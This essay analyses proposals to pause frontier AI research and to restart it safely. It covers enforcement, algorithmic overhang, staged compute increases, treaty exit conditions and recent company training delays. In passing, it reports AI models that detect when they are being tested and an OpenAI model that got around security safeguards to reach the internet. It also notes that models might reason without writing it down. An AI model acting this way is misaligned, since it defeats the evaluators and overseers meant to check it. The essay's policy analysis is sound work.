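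Governments could set up whistleblower channels and interviews quickly. Checks on how chips are used would first need a lot of technical development, so a ban that began soon would depend mostly on people reporting one another.

### How far progress would fall

Scher expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to about 1% to 10% of its earlier level. Researchers would face possible prison sentences and social stigma, and investors would leave. Scher calls the figure speculative and sensitive to whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

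Progress might fall by less than research effort does. When thousands of people work on the same problems, many of them test similar ideas, so a tenth of the effort could still produce more than a tenth of the discoveries. Researchers also don't all contribute equally, so if the remaining tenth of researchers worked for a well-funded government project, they could achieve much more than a tenth chosen at random.

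Algorithmic progress might also slow by more than that. People who work in secret can't easily share results or hire, so they would repeat one another's mistakes. They would also have little chance to confirm on a large cluster that a method works at scale.

The table shows how much this matters for a five-year halt. In the "square root" rows, progress is proportional to the square root of effort, which only illustrates how overlapping work could soften a ban's effect.

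| Effort that remains | Relation to progress | Share of normal progress | Five-year gain if normal is 3× a year | Five-year gain if normal is 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Proportional | 1% | 1.06× | 1.12× |
| 1% | Square root | 10% | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| 10% | Proportional | 10% | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| 10% | Square root | 32% | 5.7× | 38× |

Without a ban, the gains would be 243× and 100,000×, so even the worst case in the table is a large improvement. Whether it is enough depends on how the ban affects safety research. Suppose safety methods start one order of magnitude behind and normally gain 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. In the last row, the pause would last 2.2 years if efficiency normally improves 3× a year, or 3.5 years if it improves 10×. If the ban also halved the pace of safety research, the pause would last nearly seven years in the 3× case, and the gap would never close in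 the 10× case.

### Research that is hard to classify or detect

Some research serves both safety and capability. Belrose wrote in *AI pause will likely backfire* that the two are "almost inseparable". If officials banned everything that might improve capability, they would stop much of the safety work that the pause is for. If they allowed everything with a safety purpose, companies could relabel their capability research as safety work.

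Scher suggests that high-risk organisations register their research plans in advance. Registration would prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse, but reviewers would still have to predict what the research will lead to, which is often impossible. Officials could also test whether new models are more capable than their training compute and approved methods would explain. Scher warns that nobody can predict capabilities well enough for such a test to prove a violation, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. An unexplained gain would therefore only be a reason to investigate.

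A ban would have to cover data, since better data has been a large source of efficiency gains. But companies routinely sort and filter their data, and it is hard to say which changes count as forbidden improvements. Scher's possible rules include a limit on the amount of AI-generated data and a list of subjects that the data may cover. Inspectors would also have to confirm which data a company had used, and the methods for that are not ready.

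Small experiments are hard to detect, even though they are easy to define. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, which Scher considers effectively undetectable. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100s, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Inspectors would therefore have to look for the researchers. Scher thinks it is reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, although the number rises to tens of millions if it includes every software engineer.

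AI systems that do research make that approach less effective. A secret project now needs experts, who are scarce and might report it. If AI agents could do the work, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and few people would know about it. The threat of prison, a large part of the reason for the 1% to 10% estimate, would not deter AI agents. But governments could monitor AI agents closely without the legal and moral objections that apply to monitoring people.

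Scher and colleagues meant their agreement to take effect before AI could automate AI research, but that may no longer be possible. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down deliberately. A ban that began now would have to control the models that already exist. Scher and colleagues' options include allowing chips to run only approved models, and scanning requests to models for signs of forbidden research. Both work only on chips that inspectors know about, which is why they consider secret data centres the hardest problem.

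A milder rule would limit the speed of automated research instead of banning it. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their own successors.

### Secret stockpiles of methods

Regulators can estimate the algorithmic overhang when researchers publish their methods, but secret research leaves an overhang that regulators can't measure and that may be much larger in some countries than in others.

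Suppose two countries ban capability research for five years, and efficiency would normally have improved 10× a year. One country obeys, and its progress falls to 1% of normal. The other runs a secret programme that keeps progress at 20%. After five years, the first country's methods are 1.1× as efficient as before the ban, and the second's are 10× as efficient. If each may now train one model with the same compute, the second country's model will have about nine times the effective compute of the first's. That is a lead of about seven months at the normal pace, similar to the American lead over China today.

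Countries' stockpiles of unpublished methods would differ even if everyone obeyed the ban. Leading companies already keep many methods secret, and Scher estimates that openly published work is perhaps several months behind them. A ban would stop new research, but people would still know these methods, so the countries with the leading companies would start with the largest stockpiles.

Theft reduces this difference. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have worse American algorithms and models to steal. Better security at American companies would also slow China, but it would make the two countries' stockpiles less alike and harder for either side to estimate.

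Hidden methods matter most under the equal-capability bar, because the regulator uses an estimate of the efficiency gain to set the permitted compute. In the example, a regulator who assumed that both countries had obeyed would let the second country train a model with nine times the intended effective compute.

Suspicion alone can also do harm, because a government that fears a rival has stockpiled algorithmic progress may want to resume early, even if the stockpile doesn't exist. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Scott Alexander treats the possibility that China might agree to a pause and then secretly break it as a worry worth debating. Americans could give China the same reason to worry.

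If the whitelist stayed in force when training resumed, developers would have to declare any new method before using it in a large run, and regulators could first measure its effect on small models. The whitelist would not stop a country that left the agreement from using all its hidden methods at once.

A ban could also change what people look for. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* quotes and replies to a critic, Leicht, who expects motivated people to seek routes to advanced AI that those enforcing a pause would miss. Such routes would probably depend less on large clusters and the international chip supply chain. If someone found one, the stockpile would contain methods that the monitoring system was not designed to catch.

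### When one company stops by itself

A company can stop its own research without a treaty, and in autumn 2026 people who take the dangers of AI seriously argued about whether it should. In his essay "Against SURA", Alexander criticised the view that a company should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" whatever its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises the essay as arguing that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that stopping alone would damage the fallback plan.

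That fallback requires careful companies to stay ahead. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) says they would build very powerful AI as early as possible, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. He objects that this amounts to an openly nationalistic plan to race ahead. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's later reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause arranged among the most safety-minded companies.

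Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander, arguing that monitoring and delays set a company back, so only one with a lead can take them on. If the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. Anthropic similarly warned in June that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

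Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company announces a pause on its own terms, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if other companies don't follow. The company could stop only its frontier training runs or also stop small-scale capability research.

Whether a pause covers all capability research or only frontier training runs makes a large difference to the overhang and to the company's lead. Suppose a company pauses for six months while its rivals keep increasing training compute 5× a year, and then resumes with a run the same size as before. If it stopped only its frontier runs and continued research at full speed, it would fall 2.5 to 3.6 months behind where it would have been, because it could use its new methods immediately. If it stopped all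 capability research too, it would fall six months behind. The narrower pause sets the company back less, so it is easier to accept, but it leaves a larger jump in capability when the pause ends.

Moving staff to safety work puts a company between the two. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next model in November but put this off until January, a wait of six weeks or more, so that it could first improve security and alignment. A commenter on the post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That should reduce the overhang from the delay, although other capability research continues.

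Irving also disputes that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do too, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' actions, which companies seldom do. But Irving's own plan has a similar weakness, since a company must judge whether its rivals have also paused before it decides to resume. The company could see whether they had released new models, but not whether they had stopped small experiments.

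Mowshowitz thinks reasonable forms of a company stopping on its own would probably help even Alexander's fallback plan, but is unsure. The disagreement depends largely on whether rivals would follow. If they did, a short pause by one company could lead to the mutual pause that both Alexander and Irving want. If they didn't, Irving's company would resume after losing a few months, a much smaller loss than Alexander fears from a company that stops for good.

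Lifland proposes the same kind of conditional pause for the United States. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a deal. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

### Surveillance, academic freedom and lost benefits

At the DealBook Summit in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow models. Max Hodak, who runs the brain-implant company Science Corporation, answered that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

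The objection that enforcement requires intrusive surveillance is stronger against a research ban than against the pause Hendrycks described. The largest training runs need huge data centres, which governments can find without watching many people. But people can do research on a few chips, so enforcing a research ban means interviewing researchers, monitoring their work computers and sometimes searching their property.

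Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That will persuade only those who think someone might build one soon. Their argument about home computers is useful to a wider audience. If research continues, governments that want to control dangerous training will have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, so a research ban could mean less surveillance in the long run. Scher still warns that governments could misuse many of the 28 measures for political repression, and that some would need extremely careful safeguards. Whistleblower programmes pose little risk of this kind.

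Academic freedom is harder to protect. Computer scientists often publish their code and results openly, but some of Scher's measures would require approval before they publish work in high-risk areas. American law already treats nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment someone creates them, but AI research has many more harmless uses. Scher and colleagues admit that their restrictions may have to be fairly broad within AI. Exempting universities would leave a serious gap, since a small academic team could discover something as important as the Transformer. Reviewing papers before publication would also let governments accumulate secret methods, because officials would have read the papers they block.

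The last objection is that people would lose the benefits of better AI. Amodei cites these benefits as one reason to oppose a pause, and wolajacy fears that nobody would ever restart development. Grace (2026) replies in *Live disagreements with people around me* that people are unlikely to forget about a technology if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Existing models would remain available, and researchers could still build narrow ones for medicine and other fields. Hendrycks adds that the frontier companies, apart from Google, have few people working on healthcare because most of their revenue comes from coding.

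These replies are more convincing for a pause of a year or two than for one that lasts decades. They also leave out a drawback specific to research bans. Better training methods make existing capabilities cheaper as well as making new ones possible, so a ban would keep some useful models expensive even if they posed no danger.

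## Setting the conditions and the size of the first runs

If research stays legal during a halt, regulators can still prevent a large jump in capability by requiring the first run after the halt to use less compute than the last run before it. The equal-capability bar limits the first run to C ÷ E operations, where C is the compute used in the last run and E is the efficiency gain since then.

### Starting below the old compute

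If the last run before a five-year pause used 10²⁶ FLOP, and efficiency improved 3× a year during the pause, the total gain would be 3⁵, or 243×. A run of about 4 × 10²³ FLOP would then match the old one. A new run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have as much effective compute as a run of 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP using the old methods.

The result depends on the estimate of E. If efficiency had really improved 10× a year, the gain would be 100,000×, and a run of 4 × 10²³ FLOP would have about 400 times the effective compute of the last run, so after a long halt regulators can't rely on past rates of progress. They can measure E by having a developer train models with the old and new methods at several sizes and comparing how much compute each method needs to reach the same results. If the measurement gives a range, they should divide by its upper end, because they can correct a run that was too small by allowing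 a larger one next.

The rule also has to define which compute counts as part of the run. Developers will still have the old model's weights, and if they train those weights for another 4 × 10²³ FLOP with better methods, they will probably get a better model. So the limit should include the compute used to produce any starting weights, teacher model or synthetic data.

A new model that only matches the old one may still have different effects once people use it. If the developer cuts the number of weights and the amount of data in equal proportion, a run with 1/243 of the compute produces a model with about a sixteenth of the weights. Running a model takes compute roughly in proportion to its number of weights, so the same chips could run about 16 times as many copies. Evidence about the old model may not cover that many copies working at once.

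Training a model no better than an existing one would be useful, though developers might object that it is pointless. The new model would be much cheaper to run, and evaluators could compare it with the old one. If it is harder to monitor at the same capability, the new methods are probably responsible. With a far more capable model, evaluators couldn't tell whether the cause was the new methods or the added capability.

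### Raising the size in steps

After the first run, regulators can let training grow in fixed steps of effective compute. A staged restart could work like this:

1. The developer trains a model at the old effective compute, after forecasting what it will be able to do.
2. Evaluators compare the model with the forecast, repeat the safety tests and check that the monitoring tools still work.
3. If the model passes, regulators measure E again and allow a run with, say, three times the effective compute of the previous one.
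4. If the model fails, or is much more capable than forecast, the developer may not train anything larger until evaluators have explained the result and the developer has fixed any problem.

After k steps of size r, the permitted compute is

C × rᵏ ÷ E

with E measured again before each run.

Evaluators should also be able to stop a run before it finishes, because stopping afterwards may be too late. *The Closing Window* explains that a government that knows a catastrophically dangerous model exists may be unable to confirm that a rival has deleted every copy, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so evaluators can test those copies and halt the run if capability rises faster than expected.

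The step size determines how long the restart takes. The table shows the time until developers may again use as much training compute as they did before the halt, assuming one run every three months and research at full pace.

| Step in effective compute | After a one-year halt, efficiency 3× a year | After a one-year halt, efficiency 10× a year | After a five-year halt, efficiency 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
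| 2× | 9 months | 5 years | 3.5 years |
| 3× | 6 months | 15 months | 21 months |
| 10× | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

The 5-year figure is this long because better methods use up most of each twofold step in effective compute. When efficiency improves 10× a year, those methods alone raise effective compute by 1.8× every three months. If the step were smaller than 1.8×, the permitted compute would shrink from one run to the next. Regulators who want training to return to its old scale must choose a step larger than the efficiency gain between runs.

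The pace before the halt is a natural benchmark. Efficiency normally improves 3× a year and training compute grows 5×, so effective compute doubles about every three months. Twofold steps at that interval would restore the old pace, while tenfold steps would let developers use up most of the overhang within months, losing much of the benefit of a staged restart. Twofold or threefold steps also fall well within Anthropic's old sixfold buffer between rounds of tests.

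The first run requires the most caution because its size depends on the whole efficiency gain since the halt began. After five years, that gain may be uncertain by a factor of several hundred. Each later step up in size depends only on the change in efficiency since the previous run, which is small and easier to measure.

### What a small run can't show

A small run is a poor guide to a large one when a method's gain depends on scale. Suppose developers measure a gain of 243× in test runs of 10²¹ FLOP, and the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, roughly as the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM did. The first run, at 4 × 10²³ FLOP, is about 400 times as large as the tests. Its gain would be about six times the gain measured in the tests, so its effective compute would be about six times what the developers would calculate from the test result.

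The gain would grow as training runs got larger, and at 10²⁶ FLOP it would be about five times as large as in the first run. A regulator who approved a run of that size based on the first run would underestimate its effective compute by a factor of five. If training compute instead tripled at each step, the gain would grow by only about 1.4× each time, and evaluators could update their estimate of the trend before each new run.

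Gains can also shrink with size, as some did in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues. The large run would then be less capable than planned, which would waste money but not be dangerous.

Safety problems can also depend on a model's size. A method might leave a small model's reasoning readable but let a large model do most of its reasoning without writing it down. So passing a stage should count as evidence only for the next step, even if a developer has passed five in a row.

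### How a fixed cap weakens during the halt

A compute cap, by contrast, needs to be lowered during a halt, because catch-up progress allows increasingly capable models to be trained under it. In the example above, a run of 4 × 10²³ FLOP matches the old 10²⁶ FLOP run after five years. That is below the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training, so their proposal would allow the run with approval.

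*The Closing Window* distinguishes two problems that follow. Once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the cap allows, governments must lower the cap. Later, people may be able to train such a model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and lowering the cap would then help little because nobody could enforce it.

The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year at 40% of their rated speed. The table shows when each problem would arise for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

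| Compute needed falls by | Fits under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after | Within a year's work for 16 H100s after | Cap that would block it as well after one year as 10²⁴ does today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 4.2 years | 5.7 years | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10× a year | 2 years | 2.7 years | 10²³ FLOP |
| 60× a year | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 2 × 10²² FLOP |

The two problems are at most a year and a half apart, so governments that wait for the first before planning for the second will have little time to act. The second could come sooner if people train one model across many small clusters. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or reducing their permitted size. Internet providers could also look for the data transfers that training across clusters requires. However, reducing the permitted size would mean more intrusive inspections, and a skilled group might hide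 the transfers.

The paper concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. That is right for a cap set close to the dangerous level. A cap set 100 times below that level would last more than a year even if the compute needed fell 60× a year, and about four years if it fell 3× a year. But nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level is, so governments can't be sure how much margin they have.

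Scher and colleagues would let the council of the United States and China change the limits they propose. If both countries must agree to lower the cap, one with a promising model just below it can refuse. To avoid this, the cap could fall automatically every year by the measured rate of catch-up progress unless both members agreed to keep it unchanged.

However, if the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 10× a year, the cap would have to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in two years. That would leave no range in which researchers could train medium-sized models with approval, and much of that work could be safety research. At some point, slowing capability research would do less harm than lowering the cap further.

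The same rule can lower the cap during the halt and raise it afterwards. The parties fix a limit in effective compute, raise that limit only in agreed steps, and convert it into operations using the latest measurement of efficiency. During the halt, the limit in operations falls as methods improve. After the halt, it is multiplied by the agreed step and divided by the new efficiency gain. To set the cap during the halt, the parties should use the rate of catch-up progress, since it can be faster than frontier progress.

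### How an agreement could end

Finke examines how countries could end such an agreement, assuming a compute cap signed by China and the members of NATO. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly regulate what happens when one country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

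Finke therefore proposes four criteria for judging a condition that would raise the cap:

- Accuracy: the condition holds only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a country can still leave if its view of the risks and benefits changes.
- Verifiability: all parties can tell whether someone has met the condition.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

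The list is in Finke's order of importance. The order assumes that governments expect large economic gains from AI and fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke ranks sovereignty above verifiability partly because the parties in this scenario can't switch off each other's chips, so a country that felt trapped could break the agreement and lose little except its reputation.

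Finke recommends a fixed term, with a new organisation that starts work at the beginning and specifies at the end the conditions under which AI development is safe. Countries could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months by imagining that a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a run at the limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of such a data centre so far took around four months, so members would have time to respond before the new one was ready. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had a notice period of four months or less.

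### Exit conditions and a rising bar

Leaving exit conditions out of a treaty prevents countries from resuming too early by meeting a weak one, but it doesn't prevent the treaty from ending. The parties could still end it by unanimous consent, and Finke thinks a country might claim a right to leave if an outsider came close to building more advanced AI than any member. The treaty would then end in an emergency, after years of accumulated progress and with no plan for the first runs.

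Under a fixed time limit, everyone knows when the overhang becomes usable. Finke points out that developers who expect the agreement to lapse can prepare for it, and that the parties might have to restrict those preparations too. If the parties extend a five-year term by two years and efficiency improves 3× a year, the total gain rises from 243× to about 2,200×. At 10× a year, it rises from 100,000× to 10 million×. These figures assume that research never slows, which is unlikely over seven years. The extension gives safety researchers more time, but it also makes an unrestricted restart more dangerous. A fixed date should therefore mark the start of a staged restart instead of the end of all limits.

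Four months of research multiply the efficiency gain by only 1.4 to 2.2, but a country that withdraws can use everything its researchers have found since the halt began, with no limit on the size of its first run. Better methods may also make Finke's four-month notice period too long. Finke acknowledges that construction times could fall if the parties keep lowering the cap, because a data centre large enough for a run at the limit would be smaller. Members would then want a shorter notice period so that they could respond to an outsider in time, but people preparing safety evidence for the new runs would want a longer one.

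The parties could instead wait for experts to agree that development is safe. In one of two versions Finke describes, a council estimates the chance of a catastrophe, such as human extinction within 25 years, with and without the agreement. This works well with a rising bar, because the council would have to include the effect of the overhang in its estimate of what happens when the agreement ends. But the estimate would be hard to verify. Experts could disagree widely, and a government could reject the result because it weighs unemployment or military risks differently.

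In the other version, the parties draw up a list of research problems at the start and allow development to resume when someone has solved them. Finke compares this to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The parties could easily verify a solution, but a solution, like a verdict that alignment is solved, may not hold for later models unless it works at any level of capability. One candidate Finke discusses is a programme to extract the algorithm from a neural network and prove that it meets safety requirements.

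Negotiators may also misjudge how long the listed problems would take to solve. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. If existing AI models can solve the listed problems, the condition could be met years earlier than negotiators expected. That would be good news if the solutions made the first run safe, but dangerous if the list had left something out.

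Finke's combination handles a rising bar better than any of these conditions alone. The organisation would write its conditions at the end of the term, when it could measure how much methods had improved. But countries would sign without knowing what they must eventually prove.

### Whether a moving requirement looks like bad faith

A country that has met the original requirement may feel cheated when it learns that the requirement has risen. Rivals may suspect the leading country of supporting the increase to protect its lead, and the leader may suspect a trailing country of supporting it to gain time. Finke expects pressure in both directions, from companies that want to satisfy a condition regardless of its purpose and from others who want to keep the agreement in force after AI has become safe to develop.

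Such suspicions could destroy the agreement, because in Finke's scenario the parties comply mainly to protect their reputations. Leaving does less damage to a country's reputation if others believe it was treated unfairly. Parties can disagree even about whether a member has left. The United Nations, for example, doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

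The parties can reduce this risk by agreeing at the start on a rule instead of a number. The rule might be that safety evidence must cover the effective compute of the proposed run. It would stay the same even as better methods changed the number of operations. A country would also keep some control over what it had to prove, because it could propose a smaller run if it wanted to rely on its old evidence.

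The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, offers a partial precedent. Its members regularly review the science and can vote to tighten limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, without new ratification. They knew this when they joined, so a stricter limit didn't break a promise. But algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than a chemical, and the reviews for AI would rely partly on methods that companies keep secret. Each side would need a way to repeat the measurement, perhaps by running the other's training code in a secure facility that releases only the results.

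### The Anthropic and OpenAI delays

Two companies have recently delayed training under conditions they set for themselves. Neither delay lasted long enough for the rising bar to matter much, but both show how vague a resumption condition can be.

Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model until January 2027 at the earliest. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says Anthropic decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He says no incident prompted the decision, and he considers six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

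That passage states Anthropic's aims but gives no test for deciding when the company has reached them. A rising bar also affects the two aims differently, because security work on a known list of weaknesses can be finished, while the amount of alignment work needed depends on how capable the next model will be.

Capability research continued, though with fewer people. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference to projects that include alignment. At the usual rates, six weeks of research makes training 1.13 to 1.3 times as efficient. If research is moving twice as fast, the range is 1.3 to 1.7. If Anthropic uses the compute it originally planned, the next model will in both cases need somewhat stronger evidence than it would have needed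 in November.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic gave anything up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. An outsider would need a record of what the chips were doing to settle this, because a start date isn't enough.

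Lotz reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. This rule doesn't stop other capability research, and two weeks is little time for evaluation. But it keeps each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next, and a staged restart could include a longer wait.

OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September 2026. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that this was the company's second halt in three months and came hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Lotz attributes the delay to an internal model that had got around security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards"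 in place, and it expected to have to pause again.

Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that about four weeks later, OpenAI announced it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access. Research at the usual rates would have raised efficiency by only 9% to 20% in that time. The pause also had a fairly definite task, since a company can check whether its models have internet access. OpenAI still decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough.

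Condon and Reuters describe a halt in training the most advanced models but do not mention a wider stop to research. Staff may well have moved the freed chips to other models, as they did in August.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, comes closer to an adjustable cap. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles in a commentary with the same title. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. Landymore quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the limits can rise as people gain confidence in safety measures and as human capabilities grow.

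An important advantage of limiting capability rather than operations is that better methods don't weaken the limit, since a model counts as equally capable however little compute it took. But a model's capability is hard to know before the model exists. Developers would need to forecast it from smaller runs and test the model during training. The forecasts would have all the problems of scale-dependent methods.

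Downes reports that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Developers can track it throughout pre-training and forecast it fairly well from smaller runs, so a stop rule could be based on it. But it is a poor guide to particular abilities, such as finding security flaws. Post-training or better tools can also make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity.

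A rule that requires safeguards before each threshold would be a real restriction if someone other than the company enforced it, so Downes goes too far in thinking the proposal amounts to having no limits. But a limit that rises with confidence depends on who has to be confident. If a company can raise its own limit, commercial pressure will push it to become confident sooner.

### A checklist for a resumption clause

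A clause that lets training resume has to specify the run and the evidence precisely enough that two groups of evaluators would reach the same decision. The table gives an example for the first run after a five-year halt.

| Question | What the clause should specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which run? | Total operations at every stage of training, the starting weights, any teacher models and the training methods | A new model trained from scratch with 4 × 10²³ FLOP and a declared list of methods |
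| Measured how? | Efficiency gain from side-by-side training at several sizes, plus a forecast of particular abilities | Measured gain of 150× to 243×, with 243× used to set the limit |
| Against which evidence? | The range of effective compute that the evidence covers, the safety tests and the monitoring tools that must still work | Evidence valid up to three times the old effective compute |
| Re-measured when? | Before each run, at set points during it and whenever the developer changes its methods | Tests at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the run, and a new efficiency measurement before the next one |
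| By whom? | Evaluators whom the developer can't overrule, with enough access to repeat its measurements | One team inside the company and a second chosen by the other parties |

The last row is the hardest to arrange, but parts of it already exist. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Ortutay reports that Amodei also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. For a treaty, rival governments would also need to trust the evaluators.

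The clause also needs a default for cases in which the evaluators disagree or can't tell whether a model recognised their tests. The safer default is to delay the next step but let the developer repeat a run of the size it has already passed, so that it can test a different training method or gather more evidence without increasing effective compute. If the default were to proceed, a developer could gain by making its model harder to evaluate.
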